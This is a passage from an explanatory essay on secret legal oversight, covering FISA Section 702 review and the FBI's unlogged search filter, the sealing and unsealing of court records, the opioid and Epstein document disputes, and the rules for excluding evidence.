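The hearing never took place. On 20 August Ericksen postponed it again at the request of both sides, in a one-sentence public *Order Continuing Release Hearing* (2026). The same day, she signed a removal order under seal. The government deported Haji Zada to Afghanistan on 26 August, according to the removal notice cited in JNS's *US Alien Terrorist Removal Court issues first deportation order in 30 years*. The public learned of this on 11 September, so for three weeks anyone following the case would have thought Haji Zada was still waiting for her hearing.

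According to CBS News' *Afghan woman in Texas dubbed an "alien terrorist" is deported*, the Justice Department said that it had shared half a terabyte of documents with the woman's lawyers, and that she had "conceded that she is an alien terrorist and waived appeal". Attorney General Todd Blanche called the result a win for national security and the rule of law.

Her lawyers said her choice was not an endorsement of the court. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Afghan woman whose case was the first for a long-dormant court* (2026), they accused the government of taking permanent residents to court while refusing to show them or their attorneys the evidence against them. They expected a judge to strike down the court as soon as someone challenged it.

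The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The government could have handed over a vast number of unclassified files and still withheld the classified evidence. The half terabyte might also be mostly video or copies of phones, and her lawyers had only about three weeks with it before she gave up.

Her concession is some evidence for the government's case, since she had competent lawyers and was giving up her right to live in the United States. It is weaker evidence than a concession by someone who had seen the whole case, because the likely alternative was months in jail and a hearing under a low standard of proof. She also faced possible danger in Afghanistan. Human Rights Watch's *US Activates Long Unused Deportation Court* (2026) warned that the Taliban, who regard Islamic State as an enemy, might see a woman with that label the same way. The removal court could not have granted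 her asylum, and the attorney general, whose department was trying to deport her, would have decided whether she faced torture there.

Because she waived her appeal, no higher court considered whether the procedure is constitutional or how to read the special attorney rule. Ericksen's presumption in favour of cleared lawyers does not bind the other four judges, and the government can still bring another case. Vladeck thinks the strongest challenge may come from someone who has lived in the country lawfully for years without a green card. Such a person has substantial constitutional rights, but the statute does not provide them with a special attorney.

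## Reviewing a secret programme as a whole

Nazira Haji Zada at least knew that the government was acting against her. Most people whose messages an intelligence agency collects never find out, so they cannot object. Somebody else has to review the whole programme on their behalf, usually in secret.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a well-documented American example. Since 2008 it has let intelligence agencies compel American phone and internet companies to help them collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies may not target Americans, but they also collect the messages Americans send to foreign targets. The FBI can search its share of the collection for a particular American's communications without a warrant.

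### Approving a year of surveillance

The Chief Justice selects the eleven federal judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. For an ordinary wiretap under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a judge reads an application about one target and decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Under Section 702 the judge approves a set of rules instead, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications, each on a broad subject such as counterterrorism. They attach procedures for choosing targets, searching the collected messages, and keeping and sharing information about Americans. The judge decides whether these comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable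 searches. The agencies then pick the targets themselves. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The court does sometimes refuse approval. In February 2025 it rejected parts of the procedures for a new certification on drug trafficking. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued a month later on the other certifications, repeats the reasons. Targets under the drug certification needed no link to a foreign power, and it was "virtually guaranteed" that many of their messages would contain no foreign intelligence. The court approved an amended version in April.

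Only the government has a right to appear before the court, so Congress has allowed for amici curiae ("friends of the court"), outside lawyers with security clearances who advise the judge. Since 2024 the court has had to appoint at least one for each yearly review, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. In 2025 it appointed two, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo. The judge gave them three weeks to answer set questions, such as what counts as international drug trafficking, and told them to propose limits if they thought the procedures were too weak. The government replied in writing, and the judge ruled on the 60th day, the statutory deadline.

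The amici have had some effect. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) says they objected to a scheme for checking foreign travellers against the collected messages. They also warned that adding drug trafficking to the programme would expose more information about Americans, and the government responded by restricting what the National Security Agency (NSA) could pass on.

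Unlike a British special advocate, an amicus has no client. An amicus can still argue from the text about whether a rule is lawful, but when an agency says it has followed the rule, the amicus has nobody to ask whether that is true.

### Checks outside the court

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments, and the one at the Justice Department can read the FBI's underlying records as well as its statements to judges. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a separate agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. It should have five members and needs three to conduct business, but President Trump removed three in January 2025, which left one. Its staff therefore produced its 2026 report without a vote by a quorum. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) points out the report's concern about the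 FBI searching for Americans too rarely, which is unusual for a board that had mostly focused on misuse. The report is still useful because the agencies declassified some facts for it.

The public gets yearly statistics on targets and searches. The government must also declassify the court's important opinions, with redactions, within 180 days, or else summarise them. The March 2025 opinion came out after 178 days. When the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released an earlier opinion, it said it had checked that no redaction served to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment.

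Some members of Congress may attend the court's hearings or send staff, but the Justice Department's procedures bar observers from taking notes and restrict what they may tell colleagues.

### Errors that the judges could not see

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The report listed seventeen significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had once been an approved contact of another American agency. An FBI lawyer altered an email about this and later pleaded guilty. The Justice Department conceded that two of the four orders were invalid (The Western Journal, *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability*, 2026).

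The inspector general sampled 29 other applications concerning Americans to find out whether the Page case was unusual, according to Worthy News' *DOJ office finds errors in audit of FBI's surveillance applications*. Agents are supposed to keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement in an application. In March 2020 the inspector general reported that the FBI could not produce the file for four of the 29. Each of the other 25 contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, with an average of about 20 and a maximum of about 65.

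The audit shows that a judge's approval was weak evidence that an application was accurate, because the judges read only what the FBI had written, while the inspectors checked it against the files. The department later told the court that very few of the errors were material, so the audit does not show that the wiretaps were unjustified.

In *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, Locke Step argues that inspectors could count the errors in the Page case only because they had sworn applications to examine. A search of Section 702 data produces no sworn statement and leaves, at best, a log entry.

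### The British arrangement

In Britain the same office approves surveillance and inspects it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner and a group of other senior judges must approve most warrants for intrusive surveillance after a minister has signed them. The Commissioner's inspectors then visit the agencies to see what they did, and the judges can use those findings when they consider later warrants.

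A person who suspects surveillance can also complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without proving that it happened, whereas the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 in 2013 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their messages. The Tribunal often begins by assuming that the complainant's allegations are true. It hears argument in public about whether such conduct would be lawful, then finds out in private what the agency did. This allows open debate about the law without confirming any secret. A complainant who loses learns only that the Tribunal has made no determination in their favour, not whether they were under surveillance.

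British judges depend on the agencies' candour too. In 2023 the Tribunal held that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had unlawfully kept people's data for years without telling the ministers and judges who approved its warrants.

### Searches that nobody logged

The FBI has a long record of improperly searching Section 702 data for information about Americans. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the bureau's search practices violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that violations continued on a large scale in 2020 and 2021.

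A 2024 law tightened the rules. Before searching for an American, FBI staff must write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer. The system must record the search, and the Justice Department must audit it within 180 days. The FBI's yearly count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

Since 2014, however, an FBI system had included a filter for narrowing search results. Suppose an agent searches for a foreign target's email address and gets 4,000 messages involving 300 people. The agent picks one American from a drop-down menu and sees only that person's messages. If the agent had typed the American's name into the search box, the rules for Americans would have applied. Agents could use the filter without giving a reason or getting approval, and the system kept no record of its use.

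Justice Department reviewers noticed the problem during a visit to an FBI field office in August 2024. In February 2025 the department decided that using the filter counted as a new search, and the FBI switched it off. Later that year the bureau brought back a version that logs each use.

The oversight board's staff think the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already found. That is a fair point, but the filter let agents single out an American's few messages among 4,000, which might otherwise have gone unread. The rule exists to ensure that there is a good reason for doing so. The Justice Department said it had found nothing to indicate that agents had used the filter for improper searches, but it would have had trouble finding such evidence because the filter kept no record.

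The problem came up again in the court's next yearly review, when the court approved another year of collection on 17 March 2026 but objected to filters still in use. The ruling is secret, so the details come from press reports. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court held that narrowing results to one American's messages amounts to a search for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by a legal institute that wants a warrant requirement, adds that the NSA and CIA reportedly used similar tools. The Justice Department is reportedly appealing.

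### What missing searches do to a compliance rate

Meanwhile, officials reported that the FBI was following the rules almost perfectly. The published compliance rate was 98.5% for April to November 2024 and 98.66% for the year to April 2025. ODNI's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), dated 19 March, two days after the ruling, gave a rate of 98.9%.

The fact sheet describes its figure as the rate for "FBI-Identified" searches that the Justice Department had reviewed. Any search that the FBI did not identify as a search was therefore missing from both the count of violations and the total.

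Nobody knows how many unlogged searches there were, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the FBI logs 7,400 searches for Americans, and 98.5% of them, or 7,289, comply with the rules. Suppose staff also make 2,000 searches through a filter that keeps no log, and none of those comply. The true compliance rate is 7,289 out of 9,400, or 77.5%, but an auditor who checks every entry in the log will report 98.5%. The table shows the true rate under other assumptions.

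| Unlogged searches (hypothetical) | None comply | Half comply | 90% comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95.9% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| 2,000 | 77.5% | 88.2% | 96.7% |
| 20,000 | 26.6% | 63.1% | 92.3% |

Which column of the table applies depends on the rule at issue. If staff must write down a reason and get approval first, nearly all searches through the old filter would have failed, so the "none comply" column is close to the truth. If staff only need a proper intelligence purpose, the Justice Department believes most filtered searches would have passed, which suggests using the right-hand side of the table.

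After the FBI began logging the old filter in 2025, its yearly count rose by only about 1,900. This is weak evidence that agents had not been running unlogged searches with the filter on tens of thousands of Americans, since logging those would probably have caused a larger rise. But agents may have used the filter less once they had to give a reason, and searches made with other filters may still have gone uncounted.

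FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau's searches were "per the FISA Court itself, … over 99 percent compliant" (quoted in Laperruque, 2026, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*). The court's March 2025 opinion gives a figure of 99.1%, which may be what Patel meant. That figure came from Justice Department reviews of searches in 17 FBI field divisions, and the same opinion described the unlogged filter.

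### The ruling that Congress could not discuss

The Justice Department gave Congress the March ruling in April 2026, while members were debating whether to renew Section 702. The public learned of it from The New York Times on 9 April. In a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee told the government that they expected it to publish the ruling within 15 days, but the government did not do so.

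Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection has continued because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, and the court still supervises them. The Brennan Center calculates that the current approval runs until 17 March 2027.

The 180-day deadline for publishing the ruling or a summary of it passed on 13 September. On 26 October Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote that the administration was breaking the law and seemed to want a renewal while "keeping Congress and the public in the dark". EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the ruling on 24 November. By 4 December the government had still not published it, and Congress had not decided whether to renew the law.

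The government may have had good reasons to withhold parts of the ruling, and an appeal may have complicated the review. But a summary of the court's legal conclusions would have satisfied the law. The 2025 opinion had already made public how the old filter worked, so it is hard to see why officials could not write such a summary.

Defenders of secret oversight can reasonably say that it found an unlogged filter in a classified system, which outsiders could not have discovered. Government reviewers found the filter and told the court, and the public could read about it within 180 days. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* treats the matter as largely resolved because the FBI now records each use of the filter. In 2026 a judge again objected in a closed proceeding and ordered changes.

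But reviewers missed the filter for six years after Congress began requiring records of searches for Americans in 2018. The inspector general, who had only one year of searches under the new law to examine, declined to conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

The secrecy did more damage in Congress, which decides whether the programme continues. Members could read the ruling, and Representative Thomas Massie said it was one reason he would vote against renewal. But they could not describe its contents in open debate, while officials could quote a compliance rate of 98.9%. Wired found that none of the seven fact sheets from that March mentioned the ruling. The review therefore worked reasonably well for the court, which could order corrections, but badly for Congress and voters, who heard figures from only one side.

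### Before trusting a compliance rate

An overseer who receives a figure such as 98.9% should check how the institution produced it.

- **What the institution counts.** The FBI's 7,413 is a count of different search terms, so a name that agents searched for ten times appears once. One person can also distort a rate. When the Justice Department reviewed searches at selected FBI field offices for the six months to May 2024, 5.29% of them broke the rules, but without one analyst's mistakes it would have been 1.61%.
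- **What the log leaves out.** The overseer should start from the system's raw activity records, draw a random sample of occasions when somebody singled out a person's messages, and see how many are in the log. If all 300 in a sample are there, the log is probably missing no more than about 1%. If the system keeps no such records, nobody can vouch for the rate.
- **Who reports the violations.** GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, found that in a neighbouring FBI programme the bureau relied on staff to report their own violations. The FBI acknowledged that this probably produced an undercount but had not assessed whether other tools could find the rest.
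- **Which rule the rate measures.** In the year to April 2025, 99.3% of the FBI's logged searches for Americans had a proper purpose and basis, but only 98.66% met every requirement.
- **Whether the auditors can do the work.** The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies in 2025, and its head resigned after the bureau decided to abolish the post.
- **What other reviewers have found.** The overseer should ask the institution to state in writing whether any court or inspector has questioned the figure, including in a finding that is still secret.

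## Sealing court records and unsealing them

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court works in secret by default, but ordinary American courts presume that anyone may attend a hearing or read the file, and a person who wants secrecy has to justify it. The Supreme Court developed this presumption in a series of cases that began with *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978). Broadcasters wanted copies of White House tapes that jurors had heard at the trial of President Nixon's aides. The Court recognised an old common-law right to inspect and copy court records, but ruled against the broadcasters because Congress had set up a separate procedure for releasing the tapes.

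In *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980), a judge had closed a murder trial at the defendant's request, and the prosecutor did not object. The Court held that the First Amendment gives the public its own right to attend criminal trials, so an agreement between the two sides is not enough to close one.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended this right to most preliminary hearings in *Press-Enterprise v. Superior Court* (1986), after a California judge closed a 41-day hearing for a nurse accused of murdering twelve patients. It held that a judge may close a hearing only after making specific findings that closure is "essential to preserve higher values and is narrowly tailored to serve that interest". If the aim is to keep publicity from making the trial unfair, the judge must find a "substantial probability" that it would, and that no reasonable alternative would prevent this. The California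 courts had required only a "reasonable likelihood" of unfairness.

### How a judge should decide a request to seal

Suppose someone sues the maker of a pressure cooker that exploded. The company files a 60-page brief, one page of which gives its supplier's secret formula for the rubber seal, and asks the judge to keep the whole brief from the public. Reagan (2010), in *Sealing Court Records and Proceedings*, a guide for judges from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, sets out what courts generally require:

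1. The company must ask a judge. A clerk cannot seal the brief on request, and it is not enough that the injured customer agrees. As one appeal court put it, sealing orders "are not like party favors, available upon request".
2. The request appears on the docket, the public list of filings in the case.
3. Journalists and other outsiders get a chance to object.
4. The judge gives specific reasons for sealing and explains why something milder would not work. If the reasons would reveal the secret, the judge can seal them too, but they must stay in the file for an appeal court to read.
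5. The judge seals as little as possible. Here that means blacking out the formula and leaving the other 59 pages, including any test results that embarrass the company. Embarrassment alone does not justify sealing.
6. The court unseals the material when the reason for secrecy ends, for instance when the supplier patents the formula.

The procedure for sealing court records is sound, but it depends on somebody objecting. A journalist who sees "motion to seal exhibit 14" on a docket has little idea whether the exhibit is worth paying a lawyer to oppose the motion.

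### Material that never reaches the file

Judges can much more easily restrict the release of documents that the parties exchange before trial. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the leader of a small religious group had sued a newspaper for defamation, and the newspaper demanded the names of the group's members and donors. The judge ordered the group to hand over the information but barred the newspaper from publishing it. The Supreme Court upheld this protective order because the newspaper had obtained the names only through court-ordered disclosure and could still publish anything it learned elsewhere.

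A protective order needs only "good cause", which can include sparing someone embarrassment. The same document can therefore move from one standard to another during a case:

| Where the document is | Does the public have a right to see it? | What justifies keeping it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged before trial but never filed | No | Good cause for a protective order |
| Filed in a dispute about what the parties must exchange | Weakly, if at all | Usually good cause |
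| Filed with a motion that could decide the case | Yes | A reason strong enough to outweigh public access |
| Admitted as evidence at trial | Yes | A reason strong enough to outweigh public access |
| Settlement agreement the parties keep to themselves | No | The parties' agreement |
| Settlement agreement filed with the court | Yes | A reason strong enough to outweigh public access |

The lower standard for confidentiality makes sense during discovery because much of the private material the parties exchange is irrelevant, and they would resist handing it over more if all of it became public. Companies hand over source code under similar confidentiality terms. But most civil cases settle, so most of this material never reaches a stage where the public has a right to see it.

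### Young offenders and old convictions

Federal courts must protect the identity of juvenile defendants unless they are tried as adults. Some courts seal the whole case, while others use the child's initials and redact the filings, which keeps more of the record public and protects the child about as well.

Prescott and Starr (2019), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, tested whether clearing adults' records improves their job prospects. They studied a Michigan law that let people with very few convictions ask a judge to set one aside after a five-year wait. They linked criminal records to wage records and compared people's earnings after expungement with their earlier trend. Wages were more than 22% higher within a year, mostly because people without work found jobs and people with very little work found more. Few people who received an expungement committed new crimes. Only 6.5%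 of eligible people obtained one within five years of qualifying.

The wage result probably overstates the effect. Someone who has just decided to look for a better job has a good reason to apply for expungement, and might have found the job anyway. A California reform made it possible to separate the effect of changing a record from the effect of looking for work, because officials reduced some old felony convictions to misdemeanours without being asked and in nearly random order. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, found gains among people who had probably requested the change but none among the larger group who had not. Telling some of that group about the change made no difference.

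Employers can still see a reduced conviction, so this is not a direct test of sealing. *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, by the same economists, comes closer because it covers laws that remove old records from background checks. NBER's *Does Remediation of Criminal Records Raise Job Prospects?* (2024) summarises the results from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the San Antonio area. Employment did not rise noticeably, except for a gain of roughly 0.4 percentage points in gig work such as driving for Uber. Gig platforms often check criminal records but not employment histories, while other employers can still see the gap in a CV.

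These findings weaken the case for sealing records late more than the case for sealing them early. By the time a seven-year-old charge disappears from a background check, the person may have lost a job or a professional licence because of it. New York's seal for young defendants applies while the case is pending, before most of that damage can happen.

### Surveillance orders that stay sealed

Search warrants and orders to track phones have to be secret at first, because a suspect who learned of one could destroy evidence. But they often stay secret after the investigation ends, when that reason usually no longer applies.

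*Sealed Cases in Federal Courts* (Reagan and Cort, 2009), a Federal Judicial Center study, identified federal cases from 2006 that were still completely sealed in 2008. These included 576 of 245,326 civil cases (0.2%) and 1,077 of 66,458 criminal cases (1.6%). The rate was far higher for the matters that magistrate judges handle, which include most warrants. Of those 97,155 cases, 15,177 (16%) were completely sealed, as were 8,121 cases (34%) in a smaller "miscellaneous" category.

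Stephen Smith, then a magistrate judge in Houston, argued in the 2012 article *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* that even these figures were much too low. The study did not count a case as sealed if the docket showed anything about it, even if every document was secret. Smith estimated the number of sealed orders instead. He started with the 9,330 sealed cases missing from the courts' online system. He then checked online magistrate dockets in three districts, found that 40% to 47% of cases had a sealed order, and applied the lowest rate nationwide. With a lower rate for miscellaneous cases, this added about 41,500 orders, for a total of about 50,800. In Houston, about 60% of the sealed magistrate cases involved electronic surveillance, such as access to emails, phone records or location data. At that rate, federal courts would have issued more than 30,000 secret surveillance orders in 2006, over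 thirty times the yearly caseload of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

The 60% figure is the least reliable because it comes from one city. If the true share were 40%, the total would be about 20,000, still a very large secret docket.

Smith also counted how many orders became public. From 1995 to 2007, Houston's magistrate judges sealed 3,886 surveillance orders "until further order of the court", and all but about eight (99.8%) were still sealed in 2008. Nobody had a reason to ask the court to unseal them, because the target usually did not know about the surveillance, the phone company was often under a gag order, and prosecutors had what they wanted. Smith began sealing orders for only 180 days, which the government could ask him to extend, so a forgotten order would become public.

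Outsiders have since tried to open such files, with mixed results. In 2013 the journalist Jason Leopold asked the federal court in Washington to unseal years of surveillance records, and its chief judge refused to unseal most of the older records because of the work involved. The D.C. Circuit reversed in 2020, holding that the burden on staff may affect how and when a court releases records but cannot justify keeping them secret forever. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected *Forbes*'s request to unseal orders that had required a travel-booking company to report on suspects' movements. Computer scientists have proposed cryptographic registers that would let the public check on sealed orders without reading them.

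Courts also have to keep old sealed records secure. In August 2025 the federal judiciary announced new protections for its electronic filing system after what it called sophisticated and persistent cyberattacks. News reports said that hackers had accessed sealed records in several states, that the records might identify informants, and that investigators suspected Russia of at least some of the intrusion. Some courts went back to accepting their most sensitive filings only on paper. Unsealing expired orders would have left the courts with fewer secret records to protect, although it would not have protected the informants.

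### Evidence about dangerous products

Very few civil cases are completely sealed, but important documents can be sealed even when a case's docket is public. Levine and Girion (2019), in *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century*, told Congress that Reuters had used software to search the records of 3.2 million federal civil suits from 2006 to 2016. It found that judges had allowed sealed filings in at least 65% of cases about defective products.

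That figure includes medical records and genuine trade secrets, so the reporters read the dockets of 115 of the largest groups of product cases from the previous 20 years. In about half of them, judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety. In 85% of those, the judge gave no explanation, although nearly every federal appeals court requires one. The reporters had to infer the contents of the sealed documents from passages that were still public, and they studied only the largest cases, which are not typical. The finding about missing explanations is stronger because anyone can check it against the dockets.

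In the opioid litigation, the rules failed at each stage. West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma in 2001 for misleading doctors about its painkiller OxyContin. Purdue handed over thousands of pages under a protective order. When it asked the judge, Booker Stephens, to dismiss the case, the state filed some of those pages in reply, and the public's right of access should have applied to them from then on. Stephens ruled in 2004 that the evidence could convince a jury, but he kept it sealed and gave no reasons. Purdue then settled for $10 million. "This case was sealed because both sides agreed and asked me to seal it," he later said, according to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019). At least 16 other judges let Purdue's documents stay secret in similar cases.

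The documents became widely known in 2016, after the Los Angeles Times obtained copies. They showed that OxyContin often wore off before the promised twelve hours, which exposed patients to withdrawal, and that Purdue's sales staff told doctors to prescribe stronger pills when this happened. About 245,000 people had died of opioid overdoses in the twelve years since Stephens's ruling.

No one can say how many lives earlier disclosure would have saved. Purdue pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading marketing, and OxyContin sales still passed $2 billion the next year, so bad publicity did not stop doctors from prescribing the drug. But the plea concerned how easily people could abuse OxyContin. Doctors who knew that it wore off early in patients who took it as directed would have had a different reason to be careful. Purdue denied using court secrecy to withhold safety information.

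Secrecy is hardest to defend where it kept evidence from regulators. In Mississippi, a patient's lawyer asked to show 21 of Purdue's documents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. Purdue objected that they were trade secrets, and in 2010 the judge agreed. But the FDA routinely handles trade secrets and would not have used these to compete with Purdue. Purdue also said the agency already had all or most of the documents, in which case sending them again would have done the company very little harm. The federal road safety agency has since issued guidance to judges on writing an exception for regulators into protective orders. Such an exception seems to be the least burdensome improvement available, because it gives the evidence to a body that can act on it without making anything public.

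### The case for secret settlements

Companies have legitimate reasons to want confidentiality. Al Cortese, a lobbyist quoted in Reuters' *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), said that secrecy orders contain costs, prevent bad publicity and protect trade secrets, and that a company's files do not become public property because somebody sues it. A settlement also does not establish who was right, so publishing one-sided allegations can mislead people about a safe product.

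Injured people often benefit from secrecy too. Some do not want their medical history or the size of their payment known. Ellen Relkin, a lawyer for injured patients, told Reuters that lawyers have to balance public disclosure against their clients' need for a prompt resolution (republished in Claims Journal, 2019). Her clients may be ill or short of money, and a fight over each sealed document could delay payment by months.

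A secret settlement can harm people outside the negotiation more than it benefits the two sides. Suppose a company expects 20 more claims of $1 million each if its test reports become public. It would pay up to $20 million extra to keep them secret, and the person suing would be sensible to accept. Customers who would have stopped using the product if they had seen the reports have no say in the agreement.

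The best arguments for secrecy in settlements support hiding the amount paid, the claimant's identity and real trade secrets, but not evidence of a continuing danger. Florida and Texas limit secrecy in roughly this way. A company could refuse to settle under such limits, but a trial would make the same evidence public, so the company would often still be better off settling.

For many years there was little evidence on either side of the debate over sealing court records. Arthur Miller, a leading scholar of court procedure, wrote in 1991 that no research showed court secrecy to have harmed public health or safety, and opponents of reform often quoted him. After seeing the Reuters figures, he said they helped fill the gap in the evidence and that judges should explain why they seal anything related to public health.

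### Grand juries and the Epstein files

A grand jury is a group of 16 to 23 citizens who hear a prosecutor's evidence in private and decide whether to charge someone. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure forbids jurors, prosecutors and court staff from revealing what happened in the proceedings, though witnesses may describe their own testimony. The secrecy encourages witnesses to speak frankly, stops suspects from fleeing, and protects people whom the grand jury decides not to charge, who can still need that protection decades after the investigation ends.

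A judge can allow disclosure for purposes listed in the rule, such as use in another court case where the testimony is needed to avoid an injustice. Appeals courts disagree about whether judges can go beyond the list. The court that covers New York allows disclosure in special circumstances, such as great historical interest, but the courts that cover Washington, D.C., and Florida do not.

This disagreement affected the records of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who sexually abused girls and died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial. In July 2025, under pressure to release its files on him, the Justice Department asked three judges to unseal grand jury transcripts. The Florida judge refused, saying the law there left her no choice. In New York, Judge Paul Engelmayer read the transcripts from the case of Epstein's accomplice, Ghislaine Maxwell, and refused because they contained almost nothing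 new. Judge Richard Berman also refused, noting that the department was asking him for about 70 pages while holding roughly 100,000 of its own. The New York judges' private reading was valuable because nobody else could have told the public that the transcripts were a distraction.

Congress then passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which became law on 19 November 2025 and gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its unclassified files on Epstein. Officials could black out victims' identities and details that would harm an active investigation, but could not withhold anything to spare a public figure embarrassment. In December, judges in Florida and New York ruled that the act overrode grand jury secrecy, and Engelmayer and Berman reversed their earlier decisions. The grand jury transcripts included FBI agents' accounts of interviews with girls and young women whom Epstein had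 paid for sex acts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department releasing 3 million pages from its Jeffrey Epstein files* (2026).

The department missed the deadline, then published more than 3 million pages on 30 January 2026 after hundreds of lawyers had reviewed them. It took down several thousand files because some showed victims' names and a few showed nude photographs. In some of the December files, readers could recover blacked-out text by copying and pasting it. Removing redactions also caused harm. The department uncovered six names at the request of a congressman and his colleague. After the congressman read the names out, officials said that four belonged to people with no connection to Epstein, whose pictures had been in an old photo line-up.

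Other redactions seem to have hidden too much. The department said it had not redacted any notable individuals or politicians, but it had hidden the recipient of an email in which Epstein mentioned a "torture video". Todd Blanche, who was running the department's review, later suggested that the recipient was the former head of a large Dubai company. On 25 June 2026 Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the department to reveal that name and others, including those of possible co-conspirators in a draft indictment, or to explain why it could not. CBS News' *Judge orders DOJ to either unredact more Epstein files or explain why* reports that he also ordered it to publish a log of every redaction, which the act requires. By the end of July a judge was privately comparing unredacted documents with the public versions, according to Scripps News' *Judge reviewing whether DOJ over-redacted Epstein documents*.

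The log could be more useful than any single name. Nobody can check 3 million pages, but a judge with a complete log could randomly sample the redactions the department attributes to victim privacy and see how many protect a victim.

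## Excluding evidence from a decision

Excluding evidence keeps it from whoever decides the case, though not necessarily from the public, whereas sealing a record keeps it from the public but not from the judge or jury. Kroll and his co-authors listed unscientific, inflammatory, second-hand and unlawfully obtained evidence together as precedents for oversight based on partial information, but courts exclude these kinds of evidence for different reasons.

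*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) uses the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic rules for excluding evidence. Intrinsic rules exclude relevant evidence because the verdict will probably be more accurate without it. Extrinsic rules exclude it to serve some other policy, even if the verdict becomes less accurate. The rule against evidence from unlawful searches is extrinsic, because drugs are no less reliable as evidence when the police find them illegally.

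### Rules that aim at accuracy

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. If Bob testifies that Anna told him the car was speeding, nobody can ask Anna how well she could see. American courts exclude hearsay unless it fits one of many exceptions, so the party normally has to bring Anna to court.

Judges also screen expert evidence. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have had to decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear testimony based on it. They can consider, for example, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it produces errors.

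A more general rule lets the judge exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Macleod (2023) gives *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) as a famous example. Johnny Lynn Old Chief was charged with assault and with having a gun despite an earlier felony conviction. He offered to admit the conviction, but prosecutors wanted the jury to know that it was for a violent assault. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have accepted the admission, because it proved the conviction as fully as the gun charge required without encouraging jurors to conclude that a man who had attacked someone before had probably done it again.

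### How a rational jury can decide better with less

The usual defence of rules that exclude evidence is that jurors give some evidence too much weight. Exclusion can also change what people do before the verdict, and two economic models show how this could help even if jurors reason correctly. If exclusion had no such effect, the first defence would seem to be the only one, because under Blackwell's theorem extra information never hurts a rational decision maker on average.

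*Crime and Prejudice* (Schrag and Scotchmer, 1994) starts from the fact that a jury tries to do justice in the case before it, not to deter crime. If jurors dislike convicting the innocent at least as much as acquitting the guilty, they will acquit more often than is best for deterrence. Jurors who are prejudiced against habitual criminals may instead convict too often, because they do not much mind convicting one wrongly. The paper examines whether limits on character evidence could solve this problem.

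Harshness can weaken deterrence. Suppose the police charge the same man with every burglary in his street. Jurors who know his record convict him 90% of the time when he is guilty and 80% of the time when he is innocent, so committing a burglary adds only 10 percentage points to his risk of being convicted of it. Jurors who do not know his record might convict him 70% of the time when he is guilty and 20% when he is innocent. He is then more likely to get away with a burglary, but he has a much stronger reason not to commit one, because it would add 50 points to his risk of conviction.

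*Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) considers the effort jurors put into evaluating evidence. In its example, a juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour, and initially thinks every speed from 0 to 100 equally likely. An easy piece of evidence shows whether the speed was below 20, and a difficult one shows whether it was between 10 and 50. The juror loses 100 points for a wrong verdict, 5 for evaluating the easy evidence and 35 for evaluating the difficult evidence.

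| What the juror works through | Chance of a wrong verdict | Cost of the effort | Juror's expected loss |
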